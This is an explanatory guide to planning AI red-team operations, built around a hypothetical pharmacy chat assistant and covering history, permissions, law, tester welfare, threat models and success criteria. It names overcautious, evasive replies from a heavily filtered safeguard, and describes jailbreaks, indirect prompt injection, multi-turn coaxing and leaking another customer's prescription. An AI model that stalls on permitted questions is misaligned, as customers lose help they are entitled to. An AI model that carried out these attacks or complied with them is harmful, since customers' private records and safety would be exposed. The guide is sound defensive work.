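# Running a responsible AI red-team operation, from purpose to fix

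## How red teaming came to AI, and the stages of an operation

Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail, with its owner's permission, so that the owner can fix what breaks. The people who do it form a red team. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a chatbot or an agent, which is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as sending email or running code. An operation is one bounded effort of this kind, with a purpose, a plan, a period of testing and a list of failures at the end.

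Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website. Customers ask it about opening hours, side effects and whether a prescription is ready. A red team would try to make the assistant recommend a dangerous dose or show one customer's prescription to another, before an attacker does so on purpose or a customer does so by accident.

### From war games to computer networks

Armies practised red teaming before AI developers did. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, which used blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming, traced it instead to the Soviet Red Army and the 1960s, when American analysts were gaming out how an adversary might respond (interview with The Parallax, *Why cybersecurity's future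 may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*). Both may be right, since the first account concerns the colour and the second concerns the phrase.

A war game is worth little if the enemy side isn't allowed to win. In May 1942 the headquarters of Japan's Combined Fleet spent four days gaming its plan to attack Midway. When the umpires' rulings went against the Japanese side, the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, overruled them. When someone asked what the carrier force would do if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, the answer was vague. Nobody prepared a better one, and at Midway enemy carriers did appear there. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, retold the episode as a warning in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The board defined red teams broadly, as teams that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions.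 Some play the adversary, some argue the opposite case, and some offer independent judgement. AI red teaming descends mostly from the first kind.

By the 1970s the US government was paying "tiger teams" to break into its shared computers, and they nearly always got in. The best-known exercise, Eligible Receiver, took place in 1997, when about 30 specialists from the National Security Agency played hostile foreign hackers. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*, they used laptops from local shops and software from the internet, and in under three months they reached the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and computers that control city power grids. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, is more cautious about the civilian systems, writing that the team showed it could compromise infrastructure networks but actually penetrated military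 ones, badly enough to degrade command and control. In December 1998 the Defense Department set up its first joint command for defending networks, a predecessor of today's US Cyber Command. Few red teams can hope to have more effect, and it helped that the result was hard to dispute, since it was clear whether the attackers had got into a network.

### What changed when the target was a model

In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed this one. Microsoft formed an AI red team in 2018. Early on, the team looked for offensive or otherwise harmful output as well as security holes. By October 2024 it had tested more than 100 generative AI products.

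The first large published red teams of language models date from 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes using one model to write test questions for another, with Tay as the motivating example. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports on 324 people paid to make an AI assistant misbehave. As red-team targets, language models behave quite differently from computer networks.

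A language model's replies are partly random, so the same question can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. Ganguli and colleagues made use of this randomness by showing the attacker two replies at every turn instead of one, which gave two chances to catch a harmful reply.

People also disagree about which replies are bad, a problem that did not arise in Eligible Receiver. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective. Three reviewers then reread a sample of 1,000 conversations and rated how successful each attack had been, from 0 to 4. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it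 to only 0.49.

A model can also fail when no one is attacking it. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* says that benign use can produce harmful output too, and gives this as a reason the term "red teaming" now covers much more than security testing. For example, a customer may sincerely ask the pharmacy assistant about doubling a missed dose, and a wrong answer may put that customer in hospital.

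The move to AI also changed how easily the flaws red teams find can be repaired. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that security holes in ordinary software tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a misconfigured access control, which a small code change can often fix. But many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, and it is often hard to say why a particular failure occurred.

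Since 2025 much of the attention has moved to agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a large public competition that produced widespread violations of the policies the agents were supposed to follow. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest that focused on indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, instead of talking to the agent. The organisers assembled 2,679 successful attacks from the entries, covering 41 unwanted behaviours in tool use, coding and computer use. With agents it is again somewhat easier to judge whether an attack worked, because an agent that forwards a private file leaves a record of doing so, but their behaviour is still partly random.

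AI red teaming is now routine. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) call it a central method of evaluation in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and review 228 published exercises and methods, 190 of them automated.

### The model, the product and the safeguards

A model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. A product is the model plus everything a company builds around it. The pharmacy chain rents its model from a large developer, writes standing instructions for it, connects it to the medicine leaflets and the prescription database, and adds a login page. Sinha and colleagues observe that most AI systems are built this way, and they criticise AI red teams for concentrating on the model and ignoring easier ways into the system.

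Testing the bare model and testing the product reveal different flaws. Someone who tests the model may find it willing to explain how to misuse a sedative. Someone who tests the product may find that the database lookup never checks who is asking, so anyone can get a neighbour's prescription by requesting it. Retraining the model will not fix the lookup. Microsoft's red team found a real case in a video-processing application, where an outdated component could have let an attacker gain higher privileges on the system. The flaw had nothing to do with the model, and web security specialists have known about that kind of flaw for years.

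Conversely, a weakness in the model may never reach a customer, because a filter catches it or because the product gives the model nothing dangerous to act on. Microsoft's planning guide therefore recommends testing both the model and the product, before and after protective measures are added, and testing the product through the interface customers use. It also recommends that testers state which version they tested, because otherwise a reader cannot tell who needs to address a failure.

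Those protective measures are safeguards, which include anything that prevents or blocks harmful behaviour. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. The product's builders add others, such as a filter on questions and answers, or a rule that the assistant may read a prescription but not alter it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block.

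Safeguards can fail by blocking too much as well as too little. Ganguli and colleagues tested one in which the model wrote sixteen replies and a second model passed on the two it scored as least harmful. Attackers found this version the hardest to beat, but its replies tended to be harmless because they were evasive. A pharmacy assistant that dodged every question about side effects would be safe in that sense but useless to its customers.

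### Benchmarks, capability tests and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Anyone can run it on any model and compare the results, which is a real advantage over a red team. But the inputs stay the same whatever the model replies, whereas an attacker reads the refusal and tries something else. How much this matters shows in a result that surprised Ganguli and colleagues. In earlier work on fixed tests they had found that a simple safeguard, a handful of model conversations placed ahead of the user's first message, reduced toxic output. Against live attackers it made no discernible difference. Their suggested explanation is that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people are. (Successful attacks often end up in benchmarks, as they did after the 2026 agent contest. From then on they measure resistance to attacks that somebody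 has already thought of.)

Capability tests measure what a model can do, normally with every encouragement to do it. One might test whether the model can work out which medicines are dangerous in combination. A red team tests whether a member of the public can get the product to misuse that knowledge despite the safeguards. A high score on the capability test is not in itself a failure, since the pharmacy wants its assistant to know about interactions, but the red team can use it to see where a failure would do harm. The two kinds of testing overlap in practice, and Microsoft lists dangerous capabilities among the things its own red team probes for.

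Penetration testing, the practice closest to red teaming, is an authorised attack on a computer system to find security holes. It is usually limited to an agreed list of machines, and the defenders usually know about it in advance. A cyber red team also imitates a particular adversary, may trick employees, and often gives the defenders no notice. A penetration test of the pharmacy's website might well find the faulty database lookup, but it would miss bad dosage advice because people can receive that advice without breaking into the system.

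Researchers disagree about how closely AI red teaming should follow this tradition. Sinha and colleagues want it treated as a branch of cyber red teaming, mainly because attackers take the easiest path, whether the weak point is in the model or the code. They also report the opposing view, that AI flaws differ in kind and need their own disclosure centres and bounty schemes, and that borrowed structure would hold back a young field. The first view seems stronger for a product like the pharmacy assistant, because the most damaging failures involve both the model and the software. Cyber practice helps much less in deciding whether an answer was harmful, though.

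### The stages in order

The security tradition does offer a sequence of stages. Sinha and colleagues cite a review that compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, stage by stage. None of the AI papers reported the stage before testing, in which the two sides agree on terms. Research papers may leave out routine preliminaries that did take place, so the count probably overstates how often teams skip this stage. A full operation has eight stages, each of which protects against a particular loss.

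1. Agree on purpose, permission and limits. Without this the testers have to guess what matters, and members of the Defense Science Board's task force recalled that on their own red teams they had rarely received a clear objective.
2. Write the plan, which names the likely attackers and the specific failures the testers will try to produce. Without one, whole classes of failure go untried: among the 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected, they saw none on the model's ability to write code, which their instructions had not mentioned.
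3. Contain the tests and record every attempt. An uncontained test can itself do the damage everyone feared, and an unrecorded one leaves the engineers nothing to reproduce.
4. Measure how often attacks succeed. Otherwise one alarming screenshot stands in for a rate, a misreading that Microsoft's planning guide expressly warns against.
5. Decide by a stated rule whether each attempt succeeded. Without the rule, the success rate moves with whoever happens to read the transcripts.
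6. Scale up with more people and with automation. A small team that stays small will miss whatever lies outside its own languages, trades and habits.
7. Sort the findings and give each an owner. In an unsorted list a rude reply and a leaked prescription look alike, and both can wait for ever.
8. Fix the failures and test the fix. An operation that stops short of this is, in the words of Majumdar and colleagues, "merely a performative exercise".

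The sequence then starts again, because a fix can create a new vulnerability and products change every few weeks. In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo to the incoming US administration, MITRE cautions that a system that has been tested and repaired is "safer" in the areas tested, and that nobody should call it safe in general. For example, a team that spent two weeks on prescription records has learned nothing about dosage advice.

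## Agreeing on purpose, permission and limits before testing

A pharmacy's tester and a blackmailer could use the same attack to make the pharmacy's AI assistant read out a stranger's prescription. The tester's attack is defensive because of agreements made before testing starts. The system's owner gives permission, and a named person agrees to receive the findings and fix the problems found. The testers agree to collect only the evidence needed to show each failure, and both sides write down when testing must stop.

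### Permission, proof and stopping

The pharmacy chain does not own the model, so it also needs the developer's consent, or at least terms of use that allow testing. Otherwise, a developer that sees a stream of jailbreak attempts from one customer may close the account. The chain needs the same permission from any other company whose computers are involved, such as the database host. A written permission names the systems, the testers and the dates, and gives a phone number for anyone who notices the attack and wants to know whether it is real.

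The promise to fix problems also needs a named person responsible for it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for red teams to settle, including who is in charge of each repair, how anyone will check that it worked, and what will hold the responsible person accountable. The paper places these questions after testing, but it seems better to answer them beforehand, since engineers who first hear of an operation when its findings arrive will already have planned other work. The paper places another question, how much risk the owner will accept, before testing. The pharmacy might decide to delay the launch over any leak of a customer's record but not over an occasional rude reply. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that everyone involved say at the outset what the system must never do, because the answers often reveal unstated assumptions.

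Retrieving one record is enough to prove that the database lookup doesn't check who is asking. Ideally, the record belongs to an invented customer whom the chain has added to the database for testing. A tester who downloads four thousand real prescriptions as stronger proof has committed the breach that the operation was meant to prevent. Engineers will want to know how often the attack works, and testers can measure this by repeating it on the same invented record.

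Stop conditions work best when they describe something a tester can see. A tester in the middle of a successful attack is badly placed to judge whether things have gone too far. The pharmacy's might look like this:

| What happens | What the tester does | Who decides whether to resume |
|---|---|---|
| A real customer's data appears | Closes the session and copies nothing | The privacy officer |
| The assistant changes or sends something outside the test system | Halts every test that uses the same tool | The engineer who runs the system |
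| The output may be illegal to possess | Stops, does not copy or forward it, and phones the lawyer | The lawyer |
| Outsiders seem to be using the same attack already | Reports it at once, without waiting for the write-up | The head of security |
| The work becomes distressing | Hands the task over, with no need to give a reason | The tester |

Technical isolation makes the first two events less likely, but the testers still need to know what to do if it fails.

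### When the law requires testing

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed federal agencies to write guidelines for red teaming. Feffer and colleagues counted eight mentions of red teaming in the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The firmest duty to test now comes from Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attacks) to find and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

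Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A code of practice from July 2025 adds some detail for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

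American developers have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It gave no dates at first, but the companies agreed to some in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*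 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Hiring an auditor is also different from commissioning an attack, because an auditor may check whether a company follows its own rules without trying to break the model. Feffer and colleagues cite older security work by Wood and Duggan, who insisted that red teaming "is not an audit" and warned that people who mistake it for one may share less about possible weaknesses.

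Neither Article 55 nor the accord binds the pharmacy chain, which only rents a model. The chain has other duties, such as data protection, but it decides for itself whether to red-team. It can at least ask the developer what the required tests covered, and focus its own testing on the database and the dosage advice, which the developer has never seen.

### Protection for outside testers

Researchers often test models without an invitation, which may break the terms of use. Companies may then close their accounts or sue them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect people from lawsuits if they test in good faith and in the public interest, and follow established practice for reporting security holes. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from closing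 those people's accounts.

For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition concerned who decides what counts as good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic kept that decision to themselves, so a company embarrassed by a finding could conclude afterwards that the finder had acted in bad faith. Companies, for their part, reasonably worry that anyone caught jailbreaking a model can claim to be a researcher. The reporting rules help here, because someone who tells the company privately and gives it time to respond has behaved quite differently from someone who sells the flaw.

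The clearest advance since then is in the European code of practice. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model and publishing the results, as long as the evaluators do not, for example, deliberately disrupt the service or misuse customers' data. That amounts to both safe harbours, though mainly for evaluators the company has accepted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined. In the same year, Majumdar and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours for AI red teamers, which suggests that protection remained patchy.

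Commissioned testers have the simpler protection of a contract. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents from leading laboratories agreed that laboratories should hire external red teams before deploying powerful models.

### What testers may not generate

A company's promise not to sue does not protect testers from criminal law. Child sexual abuse imagery is the hardest case, because a successful test produces illegal material. In the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government accepted that existing law blocked companies from testing for such imagery or exposed them to serious legal risk. As a result, developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against such imagery, also said in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that a tester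 could commit an offence by inadvertently producing an image.

Ministers announced a remedy on 12 November 2025. It became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the two sections came into force on 29 June. They only give the Secretary of State the power to create a defence, through regulations that Parliament must approve, for people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test. No such regulations appear to have been made by early December 2026, and nobody can rely on the new defence until they are.

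The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as bodies that might qualify for authorisation. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees. They may also make it an offence, punishable with a fine, for an authorised tester to break the conditions. The government wanted this power because the underlying crimes are so serious.

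The defence could cover much more than images of children. The list of relevant offences includes extreme pornography, sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent, and guidance on how to abuse children. Guidance can be plain text, so the rules matter for testing chatbots as well as image generators. A separate new offence of making or supplying a tool designed to create child abuse images carries up to five years in prison, but it had not come into force by August 2026. The Act does not require anyone to test. *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, a BBC article, reported in November 2025 that some campaigners were already arguing that the government needed to do more.

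Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold (2026) warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* that merely providing a generative model can expose developers and researchers to legal risk. In the United States, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford has urged Congress to let companies test their models for child sexual abuse material without fear of prosecution, a proposal set out in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pfefferkorn renewed the call in January 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent. According to a summary by Newser, the argument rests on a 2022 precedent, when the Justice Department protected good-faith security researchers, but only after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

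Most operations should put this material out of scope. Specialist teams that cannot avoid the subject need legal advice and a reporting procedure before they begin. The Tech Coalition, an industry body, advises in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* that tests should resemble what offenders do while staying within the law. Those two aims still conflict in Britain.

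### Handling dangerous outputs

Most harmful outputs are legal to keep but unwise to share widely. Suppose a tester gets the pharmacy assistant to explain which common medicines make a lethal combination. The transcript is both evidence of the fault and a set of instructions. The project's general list of findings should therefore give only the finding's title, severity and owner, and the transcript should be kept in a folder that only the people fixing the fault can open. A pharmacist or toxicologist should judge whether the answer is correct, because accuracy affects how serious the finding is and most testers cannot assess it.

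Developers use specialists in much the same way. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, some companies chose experts in national security, medicine or law, and sometimes gave them a version of the model without its safeguards. Such a version needs tighter control than the product, because anyone who obtains it can misuse it without having to bypass safeguards.

Majumdar and colleagues note that stored logs endanger people's privacy for as long as they exist, but also contain lessons that later teams will need. The pharmacy could therefore keep the description of each failure indefinitely and set a date for deleting the raw transcript, perhaps once the repair has passed its tests.

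There is no settled standard for what to publish about a red-team exercise. Of six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, only three had led to the release of specific examples of harmful behaviour. Developers held back details about models already in public use, or about national security, for fear of helping attackers. That fear is legitimate, but it does not justify everything they withheld. A company can safely reveal which risks its testers never examined and what the operation cost. None of the six reports gave a full cost, although that figure would help outsiders judge whether they could afford to do such work.

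### The people who do the testing

Spending weeks reading and inventing harmful material can damage testers' mental health. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) links the strain to repeatedly playing a malicious person, working out what harm would follow, and writing it down. Content moderators also see harmful material, but they don't have to get a model to produce it. The paper treats testers' mental health as a matter of workplace safety, and places the duty of care on both the organisations that sponsor red teaming and those that run it.

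Researchers seem to have described the strain on red-teamers better than they have tested remedies for it, and some of the evidence comes from related jobs. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies sometimes offer professional red-teamers counselling through an employee assistance programme. But therapists are scarce, and stigma keeps some people away. Checking on testers' wellbeing can turn into surveillance. Employers also have a reason not to look, because finding serious harm increases their legal liability. Gillespie and colleagues rate support from people in similar roles, family and friends most highly, but write only that it "may be" among the most effective protections.

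Gillespie and colleagues doubt that automation will remove the problem, even though a program can read the worst material instead of a person. People will still do part of the work, and an employer that believes the machines have taken over may cut the support for them. Working in pairs, rotating the worst topics and letting anyone refuse one would cost the pharmacy very little, which is reason enough to do it without waiting for a trial.

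Secrecy about findings also interferes with this kind of support. A tester who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement may think it forbids talking to a partner or a counsellor about a bad day. The agreement should state clearly what testers may discuss, for instance the nature of the work but not the transcripts.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues used the term "security theatre", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer, for the habit of offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about a model. The six exercises they reviewed covered Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Problematic behaviour appeared in all six, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies often did not report what they had done about the problems, so outsiders had trouble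 judging whether the fixes were adequate.

The effort also varied widely. Developers red-teamed two of the models for six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes for a task, so they tended to go for the easiest failures to produce. Even a thorough team may have little influence. Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, because they have a conflict of interest, while outside testers who would recommend it usually lack the power to stop the release.

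The finding about releases is weaker than it looks. Feffer and colleagues searched for public reports and news stories, but a company that abandons a model after red teaming has little reason to publish a report about it, so their search would tend to miss the cases that count against the charge. Repairing a model and then releasing it can also be the right decision. All six exercises date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how companies behave now. The paper also reports that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which mere theatre would not have done.

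The complaint about purpose is stronger. If nobody has said in advance which result would delay the launch, it can go ahead whatever the testers find. The pharmacy's managers could commission an honest operation, receive an alarming list of problems, and still announce truthfully that experts had red-teamed the assistant. A written threshold doesn't force the managers to act on the list, but it makes it harder for them to hide that they ignored it.

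### Models and systems

Like Sinha and colleagues, Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams concentrate on the model, and they add that the teams also neglect the organisations and people around it. Companies usually attack something they have already built, whereas red teaming began as a way of challenging a plan. Majumdar and colleagues would start before anything is built and continue through seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it would ask how customers might come to rely too much on the system, and at retirement, what should happen to the stored data. Lawyers, managers and ethicists would take part because engineers are unlikely to raise all of these questions alone.

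*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025) describes AI red teaming as imitating real attacks on complete systems, to get beyond safety benchmarks for models. So at least one large team, Microsoft's, already does some of what the critics want. Majumdar and colleagues cite the Microsoft paper in support of their complaint. The two groups seem to agree on the aim and differ mainly over how far beyond the finished product a red team should look.

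Widening the red team's job also carries a risk. In a well-run company, other people already do many of the tasks on the longer list, such as checking suppliers or watching for a gradual decline in accuracy. A red team responsible for all of them would never finish, and the term "red-teaming", which Feffer and colleagues already find too vague, would become vaguer. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their scheme requires organisations to change how they work, that methods from computer security may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically, and that much of the necessary tooling doesn't exist yet.

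The early questions are still worth asking, and asking them takes little effort when the two sides meet to agree on purpose. The pharmacy might discover that most customers only want to know whether a prescription is ready. The assistant could then work without the medicine names and doses in the database, and the testers could not make it reveal them.

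## Writing the plan before the first attempt

People who have seen the results find it hard to choose fairly how to count them. Even if both are honest, a manager who wants to launch the pharmacy's assistant will notice that a leak took forty messages to produce, while a tester who spent a week on the attack will notice how little skill it needed. If they write the plan before the first attempt, they decide how to count the results without knowing whom those decisions will favour.

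The assistant answers questions about medicines and looks up customers' orders, so the testers have two goals. Goal A is to make it reveal another customer's record. Goal B is to make it give dosing advice that breaks the pharmacy's policy. A computer can check most attempts at goal A, but a pharmacist has to judge attempts at goal B, which affects much of the plan.

### Choosing whom to imitate

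A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what harm would follow. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to identify what they want to protect before considering attacks. This includes databases and passwords, as well as users' safety and their trust in the answers. Microsoft thinks teams often give too little protection to abstract things such as trust.

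In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's red team sets out a threat model under five headings: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the tactics they use, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact. Testers start with the impact, asking what harm could follow given what the system can do and where people use it, then work backwards to the routes an attacker might take. The same model can do far more damage summarising patient records than helping a novelist. The system's capabilities also rule out some attacks, since there is little point in sending encoded instructions to a small model that cannot decode them.

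The flaw in Microsoft's video-processing application fits the form. The actor was a hostile user, and the testers planned to look for ordinary security holes. The weakness was in an outdated component that let an outsider make the application's server send requests to internal resources, and the impact was a gain in privileges. The service's operators updated the component and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

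The actor may also mean no harm. In other operations, testers imitated users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked of self-harm. Microsoft's red team argues that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it, and complains that most safety research assumes an attacker. For goal B, the main actor is therefore a worried customer who asks about a missed dose at eleven at night. For goal A, it is a nosy neighbour or a former partner with an ordinary customer account.

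An adversary's resources matter as much as their motives. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes matching the testers' expertise, access and time to the adversary, from persistent groups without state backing to the best-funded states. The pharmacy's nosy neighbour has far fewer resources than any of these, but imitating one is still a serious test. Microsoft's team found that simple techniques often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, which typically need full access to the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that testers may underestimate the danger if they have fewer resources than the real attacker, and exaggerate it if they have far more.

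Without an agreed threat model, people start arguing about whether an attack was realistic as soon as the chatbot leaks something. The product manager objects that no customer would spend three hours coaxing a chatbot, and the tester replies that a stalker would. They cannot settle the argument, because each already knows the result and can pick an attacker who supports their side.

### Drawing the boundary

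The scope lists which systems, actions and topics are open to testers and which are off limits. For the pharmacy, it has to include the order lookup, even though the lookup contains no AI, because goal A would mean little without it. Microsoft's red team found that language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones, so ordinary software also deserves attention. If the tested system is an agent, its instructions also need to state what it may touch, matching the scope.

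A narrow scope is easy to check and satisfy, but testing from a list can only find harms that somebody has already put on it. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One of them wrote prompts to see whether a government-developed chatbot would reproduce any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. Another worked in a team of four that divided up a list of keywords for a social media bot and discussed nothing beyond the assigned words.

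In another of those interviews, a tester described leaders who changed the scope after seeing results. A team testing weather prediction software found that it could pause the sensors linked to the AI system. The team had also generated invented weather disasters, which the leaders at first liked as promotional material. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. This is only one tester's account, and the leaders may have had good reason to worry about the sensors. If so, they could have put the sensors out of scope on the first day, without raising suspicion that they were burying a result.

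### Where definitions of harm come from

Each goal contains a definition of harm, and testers often adopt one without examining it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who work with red-team datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations designed to make a model misbehave. Twelve had built their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

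Interviewees who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm too. Two took their harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of 500, and another used BeaverTails, which sorts harmful questions into 14 categories. One interviewee used two companies' safety tools to filter conversations, keeping a prompt only if the first tool flagged it and the second flagged the model's reply, so the two companies' definitions of harm determined what the dataset could contain. Interviewees rarely challenged these definitions, though one removed 100 copyright prompts from a dataset because he disagreed with how it defined a copyright violation.

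Even people who selected from existing data ranked harms. One gave most of the space to illegal suggestions because he considered them more severe than fake news about celebrities. People who built datasets from scratch made similar choices. A team that wanted to test for stigma asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

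Nineteen of the 22 tests used only single questions and replies, which limited what they could find. A model that refuses a blunt request may comply over a longer conversation. The pharmacy's customers will also rarely put everything into one message. A parent may mention a child's weight early on and a second medicine five messages later, and the advice may be dangerous only because of the combination.

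Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found that interviewees often hadn't identified who was at risk. They tended to think of a general public, without considering teenagers or older people separately, and none had worked with experts from outside computing on red teaming specifically. This matters because an output that is safe for one group may harm another.

The study is better evidence about research than about company practice, because fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. But Ren and colleagues, most of whose interviewees worked at technology companies, found the same vagueness. When asked whom they were trying to protect, testers gave answers that included teenagers, people who easily believe others, and "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform.

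A red team can fix its categories of harm before testing or draw them from the data. One of the 22 practitioners chose 22 categories in advance. Another first collected real conversations with a chatbot and then sorted them into six types of risk. According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, drawing categories from the data catches unexpected harms that a fixed list may miss, but a fixed list keeps the work tied to its purpose and depends less on whoever does the sorting.

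Microsoft's planning guide recommends that testers first explore freely, turn what they find into a list of harms with definitions and examples, and then test against that list while adding to it. The pharmacy can do the same as long as it counts results from the two periods separately. A failure found during free exploration is still a finding, and someone has to fix it. But if testers write a goal because an attack has just worked, and then count that attack as a success, they inflate the attack success rate for that goal.

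### Settling what counts as success

For goal A, the chain adds twenty invented customers to the test database. Each has an order number, a medicine and a delivery note that appear nowhere else. An attempt succeeds if the reply contains one of those values from any account except the tester's own, and a short program can check this by exact match.

The match also helps when a chatbot invents a plausible prescription for a named neighbour, which a tester who doesn't know the real record could easily mistake for a leak. But exact matching misses some real leaks. If the assistant replies that a neighbour takes something for epilepsy, it has revealed the most sensitive fact in the record without repeating any planted value. A person therefore reads every reply that discusses another customer but doesn't match a planted value.

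Goal B depends on having a policy specific enough to show whether a reply breaks it. The pharmacy's rules might allow the assistant to repeat the dose printed in a leaflet, forbid it to work out a dose for an individual, and require it to send anyone who has taken too much to emergency help. Two pharmacists then independently read each reply and record which rule, if any, it breaks.

Some replies will still be hard to judge. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues heard of models that refused a request and then answered it anyway, and of bomb-making instructions that were too inaccurate to be dangerous. For the pharmacy, though, an invented dose may be more dangerous than a correct one given against the rules. The plan should therefore count a wrong dose as a success for the tester, even if the assistant adds warnings.

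Microsoft's red team lists the difficulty of measuring such harms among its lessons, and points out that people need a detailed policy to judge whether a reply was harmful. Goal B is therefore easier to redefine after the attempts. If the chief pharmacist doesn't define a breach until the week before launch, while reading forty borderline replies, the success rate may fall even though the assistant hasn't changed.

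### Fixing the version and the access

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access that outside testers may get. An early model without safeguards may reveal new abilities in time to plan for them, but it can be awkward to use and unlike anything the public will see. A model with some safeguards lets testers check its refusals. A later version adds the product's own protections, though it may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that follow a launch. Only the released product has all of these, but the public is already using it when testing begins.

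Developers can give testers more than one version of a model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates.

The pharmacy wants to know whether customers will be safe next month, so its testers need the version it plans to launch, with every safeguard on. Two of them also read the assistant's standing instructions. An outsider wouldn't normally have these, but reading them saves days of guessing. The testers must note which attempts relied on them. In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the model's settings, tools, safeguards and surrounding software, because any of these can change the result.

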